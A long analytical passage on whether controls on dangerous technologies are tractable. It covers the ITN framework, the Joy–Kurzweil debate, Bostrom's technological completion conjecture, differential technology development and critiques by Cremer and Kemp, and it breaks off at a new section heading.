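# The objection that regulating or halting dangerous technology is intractable

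## What the objection says and who holds it

The tractability objection is that controls on dangerous technology should not be a priority for money and effort, because work on them achieves too little. A technology control here means any deliberate rule, ban, funding limit or norm that slows, shapes or stops the development or use of a technology. Examples include a treaty against a class of weapons and a funder's refusal to pay for a type of experiment. Someone can make the objection while agreeing that the technology is dangerous, and even that the world would be better off without it, because the objection is about how much an extra dollar or an extra year of somebody's work would change.

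The objection matters most to members of the effective altruism movement, who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They rank problems to decide what to work on, and a grave problem can rank low just because nobody expects to make progress on it.

### How effective altruists compare causes

Holden Karnofsky first set out the usual method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a research project on giving that later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into quantitative form in late 2014. As EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives it, the method has three factors, each of them a ratio:

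- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply them and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the second factor. Suppose the expected harm from a hazardous technology is 10 million years of healthy life lost each year, and campaigners spend $10 million a year trying to restrict it. Removing 1% of the danger would then save 100,000 healthy years. If doubling the budget would remove 1% of the danger, and returns are constant over that range, a 1% increase of $100,000 would remove 0.01%. That would save 1,000 healthy years, at $100 each. If doubling the budget would remove only 0.01% of the danger, as a sceptic might claim, each healthy year would cost $10,000.

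The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses the same scheme but calls tractability "solvability". In its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a problem scores 8 if doubling the direct effort would solve the rest of the problem, and loses two points for every factor of ten below that. The sceptic in the invented case has moved the score from 4 to 0. The organisation admits that solvability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score because it requires a forecast, and that the score usually comes down to judgement when a problem needs new techniques. Its example of a problem that may fail on solvability is ageing, which underlies almost two thirds of global ill health. Very few institutes study the causes of ageing, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about.

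In its scoring scheme, 80,000 Hours treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction, so a ban can be tractable even if it will probably fail. It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. Almost anyone would score "stopping technological progress" close to zero, but "stopping one kind of experiment on viruses" might score quite well. Much of the disagreement over controls comes from people having broader or narrower proposals in mind.

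A low tractability score can also plausibly reduce a cause's priority only so far. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, considers someone who would still put significant resources into a much smaller cause because the larger one might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa argues that this is a strong claim, since it implies that the smaller cause is unusually tractable, that returns depart sharply from the usual logarithmic pattern, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the larger cause. An opponent of technology controls will usually mean the last of these.

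The logarithmic pattern may not describe controls on technology well. A campaign for a treaty could achieve almost nothing until it is big enough to win, and then achieve a great deal. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version of the framework for problems with constant or increasing returns. It replaces neglectedness with a factor they call leverage.

### The exchange between Joy and Kurzweil

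The modern debate began in April 2000, some years before effective altruism, with Bill Joy's *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that the products of genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics might copy themselves. He also thought they would be harder to contain than the weapons of the twentieth century. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit. Building a nuclear bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which somebody has to mine and refine, while misusing genetics may require only knowledge, which can be copied freely.

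Joy first considered other people's proposals. Some suggested that humanity spread into space, but he asked who would be responsible for those left behind. Others suggested defensive shields, such as the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's idea of an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system could attack the biosphere itself, and that the side effects of building shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He concluded that the only remaining option was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

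He acknowledged that it would be difficult. The US Senate had just rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, and Joy took this as a sign of how hard it would be to give up nuclear weapons. Checking that companies had stopped would take scientists willing to blow the whistle on their employers, and inspections on an unprecedented scale that would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Verification would be hardest where forbidden work looked most like legitimate work. He called the problem difficult, "but not an unsolvable one".

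The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted nearly all of Joy's account of the dangers, and claimed some credit for drawing Joy's attention to them, but he opposed halting the technology. He argued that nanotechnology is the result of a long trend towards making things smaller, carried forward by many separate projects with different goals, so there is no single programme to shut down. Because the good and bad uses draw on the same knowledge, a halt would also deprive cancer patients of treatments. In a competitive world, any company or country that gave up the technology alone would be committing "economic suicide". He also argued that a ban on a broad field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people, including terrorists.

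Kurzweil countered Joy's example of biological weapons with the successful defence against computer viruses. When these viruses appeared, many people feared they would wreck the networks they infected. Defences developed alongside them, and he estimated the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He conceded that computer viruses do not kill people, but thought a deadlier threat would draw a much stronger response. The precedent is still weak, because occasional failures of defence are tolerable in software, while Joy feared technologies with which a single accident or attack could be catastrophic.

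Kurzweil and Joy disagreed less than the headlines implied. Kurzweil endorsed what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded, under which researchers would give up making physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another of his examples was a ban on replicating devices that carry their own instructions for replication, so that each device would have to fetch them from a secure central server. He wrote that he and Joy differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment that was feasible and desirable. Five years later, they took the same side in a joint *New York Times* article of October 2005. According to the Foresight Institute, they questioned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus and asked for international agreements among scientific organisations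 to limit such publications. They also called for a "new Manhattan Project" to build defences against biological threats.

Other critics conceded less. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More asked how the world could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on an easily concealed technology when it had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, also rejected relinquishment, but largely for reasons other than tractability. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with Kurzweil, he argued that people have been so bad at judging where technologies lead that they should not give one up because of a forecast. His doubt about whether anyone can pick the right technology to give up would apply even if every ban worked perfectly.

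### Four aims

Joy and Kurzweil used "relinquishment" to mean several different things, and the objection looks stronger against some of them than others. In the strict sense, relinquishment means permanently giving up the development of a technology judged too dangerous. A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary or to last until stated conditions are met. Regulation lets the work continue under rules about who may do it and how. Delay aims only to make the technology arrive later, and a campaigner can pursue it without a formal halt, for instance by persuading funders to put their money elsewhere.

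Each aim has its own test of success. Relinquishment fails as soon as anyone builds the technology. A campaign for delay that gains fifteen years has succeeded, even if the technology then arrives in full. A moratorium can end because its conditions were met or because the parties lost patience, and the two endings look alike from outside. Regulation may succeed even if the technology spreads everywhere. Evidence that permanent global bans do not hold is therefore strong evidence against relinquishment, but it has little bearing on the other three aims.

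### The objection in premises

Put as an argument, the objection runs roughly like this:

1. Altruists should put extra money and effort where they expect it to do the most good.
2. How much good it does on a given problem depends partly on how much of the problem it would solve.
3. Extra effort on controlling dangerous technologies would solve very little of the problem they pose.
4. Extra effort on other work, such as defences against the same technologies, would do more good.
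5. So altruists should put their extra money and effort into the other work.

The third premise gets most of the attention, but the conclusion depends on the fourth. A cause that is a hundred times less tractable than its alternatives can still be a higher priority if it is equally neglected and more than a hundred times as important. To reach the conclusion, an objector therefore has to compare controls with something else, as well as show that they are hard.

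People who assert the third premise may mean quite different things. Some mean that control is impossible. In remarks reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), Kurzweil said the three technologies "cannot be stopped". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a similar but more careful claim that all important basic capabilities will be obtained unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. *Differential technological development* quotes the conjecture from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A flat claim of impossibility is the easiest to refute, since a single technology that people could have built and durably chose not to build would disprove it. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has argued that there are many such technologies.

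A more modest version says that control is possible but would do too much harm. Kurzweil shifted to this version in The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, where he wrote that stopping these technologies is not feasible, "at least not without adopting a totalitarian system". The qualification implies that a totalitarian system could stop them. Similarly, More said that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. Whether the harm would be too great depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much has to be stopped. Policing three whole branches of science might well require a police state, but it is much less obvious that policing one type of experiment would.

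Another version of the objection, which is easy to overlook, is that governments could control a technology but altruists cannot get them to. A list of successful bans proves that states can restrain themselves, but donors need to know whether a charity or a few hundred researchers had much to do with it, and the list does not prove that they did.

The last claim is that controls may work, and altruists may be able to help, but their money does more good elsewhere. Kurzweil also made this claim, saying in 2003 that broad relinquishment would "only distract" from building defences. Examples of successful bans cannot refute it, because someone who holds it can accept them all and still prefer to fund vaccines. But defending it requires an estimate of what each kind of work achieves, which general remarks about human nature or market forces do not provide. Someone who also believes that control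 is impossible has no need for this comparison, because trying to stop an unstoppable technology would be a waste whatever the alternatives.

### Whether effective altruists hold it

The best-known accusation that effective altruists hold this objection comes from *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge. Both research existential risk, meaning threats that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach to their field, partly because it treats technological progress almost as a force of nature. They say many effective altruists "disregard controlling technology on the grounds of a perceived lack of tractability". They compare this with technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path that human choices barely alter, and say both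 lead people to stop considering whether to halt a technology. They add that nobody has produced a compelling analysis showing that a halt would be a poor use of resources.

Their one citation for the charge is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021). Longtermism is the belief that improving the far future should be one of people's main moral concerns today. Balwit was defending it against two essays by the philosopher Phil Torres, who had argued that it was self-defeating because the advanced technology longtermists favour would bring about the catastrophes they fear.

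Her reply takes up only a few paragraphs. She says many longtermists would agree with Torres that technology is more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it, but they cannot decide by themselves to stop technological progress. Longtermist researchers typically do not call for a "wholesale pause or reversal" because, short of a disaster, that seems "deeply implausible", and here she refers back to tractability. She adds that if they called for a pause, they would probably lose the chance to steer technology in safer directions, which is possible, and that many longtermists would likely slow technological development if they could.

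The citation is partly fair, because the post contains two forms of the objection, that altruists cannot achieve a halt and that asking for one would undermine more useful work. Balwit is also describing what longtermist researchers in general do, so the post is better evidence about the group than a single author's opinion would be.

The Balwit piece cited in the footnote does not support Cremer and Kemp's charge, as they word it, that effective altruists disregard technology controls. Balwit sets aside a pause in technological progress as a whole. Joy had not asked for that, and hardly anyone does. She recommends at least one narrower control because she considers it tractable. Her list of feasible ways to reduce biological risk begins with advocacy and policy work to prevent gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more deadly or more infectious. Flexible vaccines and early detection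 of new pathogens come after it. She returns to gain-of-function research in the section on technology, and she counts research on how to slow particular technologies among the things longtermists have started.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge in a footnote that the unwillingness to stop or delay research often disappears when the subject is biological risk. They offer two possible explanations. People may think bans are more feasible in biology, though Cremer and Kemp have yet to see a convincing argument for the difference. Or the real reason may be that techno-utopians want advanced AI because it is central to the future they hope for, and gain-of-function research is not. The second explanation is hard to test because it concerns motives. Joy's essay contains a possible argument for the first, since he expected relinquishment to be harder for technologies with large commercial markets. AI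 has far more money behind it than experiments that make viruses more dangerous. This does not show that slowing AI is impossible, but it is a reason to think AI is the harder case that does not depend on wanting the technology.

The charge fits AI best, because AI is a single, valuable, fast-moving technology, narrower than technological progress as a whole but broader than one laboratory practice. For AI, Balwit mentions work with the safety teams at leading companies but does not mention a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp find the same pattern in *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. According to them, Ord rates AI the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years and acknowledges that slowing or halting its development could help avoid the danger, but he recommends research on making it safe.

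Ord takes a similar view of giving up technology in general. He writes in the book that preventing the development of a risky technology may be too difficult, but that speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones may still reduce the risk. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he described the precipice of his title as a uniquely dangerous stretch that humanity has to cross on its journey, rather than a cliff that it "can and should pull back from". This view goes beyond tractability, because someone who thinks the far side is worth reaching has a reason to reject giving up technology permanently even if doing so were easy, though no reason to reject a delay that makes the crossing safer.

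Effective altruists who replied to the charge mostly said that it mistook pessimism for indifference. One answered Cremer and Kemp on the forum that many people working on AI safety and biosecurity would be delighted to learn that powerful technologies can be stopped, and that members of the community had led calls to ban gain-of-function research. A comment under Balwit's post similarly says that longtermists would generally prefer risky technology to arrive more slowly, to leave more time for safety work. These replies are believable, but they support the charge as much as they weaken it, because people who would welcome a workable control but don't look for one, assuming that none exists, are doing what Cremer and Kemp describe. Some people also come to this assumption through argument. A forum author who signs as H.F. had defended a world in which humanity permanently stalls certain technologies,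 but added a note in January 2024 saying that discussion had changed their mind. H.F. no longer considered a permanent stall "a realistic option", and even a long pause in AI development now seemed doubtful.

Spending would be better evidence than opinion, since it shows how people act on their beliefs. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, had by 1 December 2021 given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. It had also put $55 million into founding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. Policy research can inform controls on a technology, but it is quite different from campaigning for them. The other totals group grants by danger rather than method, so biosecurity would include both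 a grant to stop gain-of-function experiments and a grant to develop vaccines. Cremer and Kemp gave the figures to show where the field's money came from. To test their charge, someone would have to check whether each grant paid for holding a technology back or for coping with it once it had arrived.

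## The view that dangerous technologies arrive in the end, so only their order can be changed

Ord advised speeding up protective technologies, because preventing the risky ones might be too difficult. Bostrom had earlier made both points. His technological completion conjecture gives a reason to doubt that anyone can keep a technology away for good. For people who share that doubt, he proposed differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing risky ones so that the protection arrives first.

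### What Bostrom conjectured

The conjecture, as Bostrom (2009) stated it in *The Future of Humanity*, is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will at some point obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

The conjecture's condition is easy to meet, since it fails only if invention as a whole stops, as it would after human extinction or a permanent collapse. It holds even if research is slow or continues only in some fields and countries. It also holds if one kind of research is banned, so the conjecture covers banned capabilities as well as encouraged ones. Bostrom reasons that neglect does not last, because a society that refuses to fund a capability may still reach it by an indirect route, or its instruments and general understanding may improve until the direct route takes only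 a tiny effort.

Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or people might never develop an important capability that they could have developed, even though research continues. Campaigners for relinquishment are trying to bring about the second outcome. The conjecture is therefore not evidence that relinquishment will fail, because anyone who asserts it has already assumed that failure. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as Bostrom's point about tiny efforts. He presented the conjecture, without claiming to be certain of it, as a bolder version of the expectation that most important capabilities will arrive, and suggested that readers who found it plausible but not strictly true could look for exceptions.

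The conjecture is about capabilities, and one capability can often come from several technologies. People could therefore give up a technology for good without contradicting Bostrom if something safer did the same job, for example if other chemicals permanently replaced ozone-destroying refrigerants. A substitute doesn't help when the capability itself is the danger, as with the ability to start a pandemic. The EA Forum's topic page, *Technological completion conjecture*, gives a looser version that drops the words "important" and "basic" and extends the claim to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow.

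Bostrom attached no date to his conjecture. He thought its consequences would depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs in place when they do, people's choices, and chance. He also noted that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. He even considered it possible that a rerun of history would have no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions.

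### The futility argument and Bostrom's answer

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, which *Differential technological development* quotes at length, Bostrom imagines a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a field because of what it might eventually lead to. Researchers protest that the cut would be futile because it would prevent neither the progress nor the danger. If a technology is feasible, they say, someone will develop it regardless of one policymaker's scruples, and the more powerful it promises to be, the surer they are that someone will want it.

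Bostrom reports this argument but rejects its conclusion. The forum post that collects these passages uses the conjecture's name for the researchers' argument, though the two differ. The conjecture is about what people will be able to do in the long run, while the researchers claim that a funding decision today changes nothing important. Bostrom answers that even if a technology is coming, it still matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context", and that governments can affect all of this by starting or stopping funding.

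Bostrom also noticed that researchers use the argument that foreigners will do the same work anyway to oppose cuts to their field's budget, but never to oppose increases. Self-interest is one explanation, but he also gives a more respectable one. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit B to its inventors and their country, and a larger harm H to everybody. Someone who believes that H will happen regardless may as well take B. This reasoning is consistent as long as H does not depend on that person's choice, though each participant who acts on it makes H more likely. Whether anyone can escape this trap depends on competition between states and firms, which the conjecture does not address.

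### Outliers and easily hidden technologies

Anders Sandberg, a long-standing colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, gives a more practical reason to expect dangerous technologies in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*. He concedes that people will not literally do everything doable. Resources are finite, and the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. But he finds this complaint uninteresting. He cares about whether a civilisation could obtain a significant capability if somebody wanted it, and that somebody may be one person or a small group.

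His examples include the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who in 1923 pointed out that genetic engineering could improve human health. Doctors now carry out gene therapy with care, but Elizabeth Parrish also underwent it for enhancement, and He Jiankui made heritable changes to human embryos, both without state oversight. Another example shows that a technology can take a long time to arrive even when no one is blocking it. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and most of it went unbuilt until 1991, although the engineering of his own day would probably have sufficed.

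Sandberg then looks at past attempts to control technology and finds that none has worked completely. Bans have done worst against what he calls "lightweight" technologies, which people can develop in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. He predicts that somebody will eventually develop a lightweight deadly technology, even if it is illegal. His reason is that the people who could build it are scattered and any large group contains some outliers, not that technology has a will of its own.

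Suppose 1,000 groups could build a lethal device, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so each year. The chance that at least one succeeds within 50 years is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99%. Now suppose a control stops nine groups in ten. The chance over 50 years falls to about 39%, and the average wait rises from about ten years to about a hundred. Over a long enough period both chances approach certainty, as Sandberg predicts, but the control greatly reduces the risk to people alive during those 50 years. The groups in this example act independently, whereas real ones buy from the same suppliers and read the same journals, so one rule about suppliers could hinder all of them and one published recipe could help all of them.

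The outliers may have good intentions. Sandberg also appeals to the unilateralist's curse, an idea he developed with Bostrom and the philosopher Thomas Douglas. It concerns actions that affect everyone even if only one agent takes them, such as releasing a new organism. Suppose such an action is harmful, and several well-meaning people each judge independently whether to take it. Their estimates of its value will vary, and the action will happen if even one of them mistakenly decides it is worth taking. If they cannot coordinate or pool what they know, the chance that somebody goes ahead approaches one as their number grows.

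Despite his prediction, Sandberg says the curse calls for better coordination and institutions, and he calls the danger a good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true. His argument is also much weaker for heavy technologies. He counts it as luck that nuclear weapons require rare substances and expensive, specialised plants, and a lone outlier cannot refine uranium in a garage. Someone who thinks that large, visible programmes are just as unstoppable needs another argument, usually one about rivalry between governments.

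### From "it will exist eventually" to "control is futile"

If the conjecture is true and research never stops, people will eventually obtain every important dangerous capability. This does not mean that effort spent on controls achieves too little, any more than the certainty of death makes medicine pointless. To reach that conclusion, an objector must also claim either that a control is worth something only if it keeps the capability away permanently, or that controls cannot change when the capability arrives, who gets it, what defences exist by then, or whether anybody uses it.

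The premise that only permanent prevention counts is hard to believe as a general rule. It is closest to true for a technology that somebody is certain to use and that no defence will ever stop, because a control would then only delay the harm. But most people would want the delay, and nobody can know in advance that a defence is impossible.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the premise that controls change nothing. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. The essay was published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Their main evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently invented the same way of smelting aluminium. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander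 Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that removing one inventor changes little, but much weaker evidence that technologies must arrive in a fixed order. Two people found the same process for smelting aluminium at the same time, but that does not mean the process had to come after the telephone. Nor was anyone trying to stop Hall or Bell. Barnett and colleagues also concede that it may be possible to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed order, because holding one technology back for thirty years while others advance changes the order.

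In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use wheels for transport. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals, but Drago answers that handcarts need none. If he is right, this is an example of the gap Bostrom left between having a capability and using it. Drago also objects that no evidence could refute this kind of determinism, because a determinist can dismiss any unbuilt technology as not decisively useful. Bostrom's conjecture has a similar weakness. It has no deadline, so no period of restraint, however long, could refute it. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to what a campaign could achieve in the next few decades.

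People who prefer to change the order in which technologies arrive cannot accept either of the missing premises, because their strategy assumes that the circumstances in which a technology arrives matter a great deal and that somebody can alter them. Given those assumptions, they can still use the conjecture to argue against relinquishment in the strict sense, but not against a moratorium, a delay or a rule about who may do the work.

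Even as an argument against permanent relinquishment, the conjecture depends on an assumption about politics. Bostrom expects general progress to make a neglected capability steadily easier to reach, but this defeats a permanent control only if the ability to enforce it does not improve at least as fast. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Jan Kulveit criticises Barnett and colleagues on this point. He writes that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent at present, but that they leave out the possibility that this could change. He thinks the trend is towards more deliberate action on a large scale. This is a forecast too, as theirs is, and a war or a collapse of trust could reverse the trend. Still, it is inconsistent to argue about the indefinite future by letting technology advance without limit while holding today's institutions fixed.

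### Changing the order instead

Bostrom proposed differential technology development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) quotes the passage in full in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom wanted defences against dangerous nanotechnology to be in place before many independent powers had offensive versions of it. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

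Sandberg sorts the helpful technologies by how they lower risk. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. Examples are carbon capture, which reduces the emissions of a power station that still burns coal, and the permissive action link, a device that guards a nuclear weapon against unauthorised use. The United States began to introduce these links in the 1960s, but Sandberg says the armed forces resented them, took years to fit them properly, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. He concludes that safety features often fail if designers add them late, which is also a reason to care about the order in which technologies arrive.

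A defensive technology protects people from a danger without changing the danger itself. Quantum computers will be able to break nearly all the encryption now in use once they are powerful enough. The US National Security Agency, Google and others are working to have codes that can withstand them ready before then, which doesn't require anyone to slow the development of quantum computers.

Substitutes reduce risk by giving people the same benefit in another way. Sandberg's main example is solar power. The price of solar modules has dropped by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings would cut it to roughly a tenth. Cheaper modules sell better, which brings the next doubling sooner. A substitute can also make controls easier to impose, because people with an alternative lose less by giving up the original. Barnett and colleagues accept this last point, and attribute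 the restrictions on nuclear power in the United States to the availability of coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity.

Sandberg illustrates why order matters by imagining a different history of the Americas. European ships brought diseases to people who had no immunity to them, and enormous numbers died. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine came in 1796, about three centuries after Columbus, but developing a vaccine does not require ocean-going ships. Sandberg notes that Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox, an older and riskier technique, from 1549, and that the practice may be several centuries older. He sees no strong reason why vaccines could not have come before the ships, and thinks they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

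Both histories end with the same two technologies, so the conjecture can hold in both, but their death tolls could differ by tens of millions. The better order would have required someone to work out vaccination earlier, not a ban on long-distance sailing, which every seafaring power would have had to agree to for centuries.

The example is more complicated than Sandberg makes it. Smallpox was only one of the diseases involved. Somebody would also have had to carry the vaccine across the ocean and give it to the people at risk, and the newcomers had often come to conquer them. Nielsen observes that a vaccine can become a weapon if one side withholds it from the other. Vaccinated invaders facing an unvaccinated population would have had much the same advantage that the Spanish had. And in 1450 nobody in Europe knew the Americas existed, so nobody could have planned to protect the people there.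 A protective technology that arrives first can help only if people see what it is for and are willing to share it.

### Whether reordering is easier than banning

Cremer and Kemp doubt that differential development is any more practical than the bans it is meant to replace. Because technologies are linked, slowing some and speeding up others worldwide would presumably take a set of finely tuned regulations. They do not see why this would be more feasible than an outright ban or moratorium, which is simpler. They also ask how anyone can reliably tell, years or decades ahead, which technologies that do not yet exist will be risky. In their view, nobody has properly explained or defended the claim that differential development is more tractable.

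The best reply to the point about fine-tuning is that much of the strategy does not require any. Sandberg reverses the unilateralist's curse by arguing that a single agent can introduce a helpful technology, just as one can introduce a harmful one. A foundation that wants a vaccine against a whole class of viruses can pay for the research without persuading any other funder, even if nine others have mistakenly turned the project down. Whether a ban works, by contrast, depends on the holdouts.

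This reply covers only the half of the strategy that accelerates defences, though. Slowing a risky technology is a form of technology control and faces the same problems as other controls. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) acknowledges that coordinating to hold back several risky technologies at once may be difficult. Someone who thinks controls are hopeless can only accelerate defences and trust that they will be good enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about that, because defences would have to be effective in every domain where a weapon of mass destruction is possible.

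A more serious problem is the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects. Sandberg himself gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Ufimtsev's superiors told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. Nielsen gives examples in which informed people still disagree about whether a technology does more good than harm. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely. In 2002 Bostrom himself listed superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, among the technologies to hasten, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects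 that few people would now put it on that list.

Defenders answer that they need to be right only some of the time. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Differential technology development* that anticipating a technology's impact and changing its relative timing are both "sometimes viable". Sandberg, a co-author, thinks prediction is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature. People could know that a nuclear explosion would be worse than a chemical one before seeing it, and experiments that make a virus spread more easily are plainly risky. According to the paper's working version (2022), the strategy may still help without early foresight, even late in the spread of a harmful technology. Renewable energy, for example, became a serious rival to fossil fuels only after their harm was well understood.

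Bans also need foresight, because a government has to know what to forbid, so Cremer and Kemp's objection counts about equally against controls on technologies that do not exist yet. However, mistakenly speeding up a technology can bring the danger closer, whereas a mistaken ban deprives people of the benefits of something harmless. That is a reason to spend on vaccines and detectors, whose protective effects are fairly direct, before spending on general-purpose technologies such as superintelligence or surveillance.

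Cremer and Kemp are right that the comparison is incomplete. An altruist who prefers differential development because it is more tractable needs some idea of how much protection a dollar buys in each case, and neither Sandberg nor Sandbrink and colleagues offer an estimate. Sandberg admits that the most famous crash programmes, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings, are poor models because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. He suggests that smaller sums might go furthest in neglected fields, where the first studies tend to yield the most, and he thinks unglamorous work is often a good sign. Nielsen adds that markets already supply safety well when the danger falls quickly and visibly on the customer. After three Comet airliners crashed in their first year of service, rival manufacturers soon learned to build safer jets. Markets do badly when the harm is slow,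 diffuse or falls on third parties, so extra money for protection probably does more good there.

### Bans as part of the strategy

Bostrom's definition of differential development includes slowing dangerous technologies, although opponents of technology controls often present it as an alternative to such controls. Sandbrink and colleagues go further and say that it may be beneficial to "delay or halt" dangerous technologies, a phrase that also appears in the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024). The earlier working-paper abstract mentioned only delay. Balwit applies the same strategy to biological risk, listing a campaign against gain-of-function research alongside vaccines and early detection.

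Slowing one dangerous line of work is also quite different from slowing science as a whole, which could backfire. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a simple model of why. Large organisations work at the frontier of knowledge and build the defences, while small ones, including those that might attack, lag *T* years behind. If a share *s* of capabilities is useful for defence and a share *o* for offence, and knowledge grows at a rate *g* a year, then

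defensive capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = (*s* ÷ *o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

With a lag of 20 years, cutting growth from 2% to 1% lowers the ratio by about 18%, because the small organisations are then less far behind. This result assumes that attackers are small and that the lag stays the same number of years, but governments have built most of the worst weapons so far. Even in the model, a control aimed only at dangerous research reduces *o* and so improves the ratio, which is a reason to be selective about what to slow.

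Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly in 2002. Bostrom had written that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while there are many independent powers and limited surveillance, and if the technology does not depend on rare materials or large factories. Nielsen replies that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also doubts that commercial potential is a fixed property of a technology. Public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without any direct legal ban, mostly by making them too expensive to develop. Nielsen's point is that if these technologies had no great commercial potential, as a critic could say, their opponents were partly responsible.

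Bostrom's 2002 passage already contains the best answer to the comparison with locks. He accepted that imperfect regulation may be enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, where a little cheating does a little damage. He was worried about technologies such as tiny robots that copy themselves in the natural environment, for which "even a single breach could be terminal". A burglary is different because the householder can replace a stolen television.

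An imperfect ban can still be useful against a threat of that kind if it delays the breach and somebody uses the time to build a defence. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) likewise argues for scaling up a technology slowly, to leave time to develop mitigations such as vaccines. A ban used this way has to last only until the defence is ready. If no defence is in prospect, it has to last for as long as anyone can build the technology, and Bostrom's doubts about a watertight ban apply in full.

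## The view that competition makes restraint unstable

Large programmes such as uranium enrichment are hard to hide, so the governments and companies that run them could in principle agree to stop. Those who doubt that they will usually argue that whoever stops first loses ground to whoever carries on. Kurzweil called this "economic suicide", but did not explain when the pressure is strong or weak. The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to do so in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. He argues that competition between states and firms selects for technologies that give power or wealth, a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism. Cremer and Kemp reject it, but consider it more sophisticated than Bostrom's conjecture. Dafoe discussed the theory in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

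### How competition selects technologies

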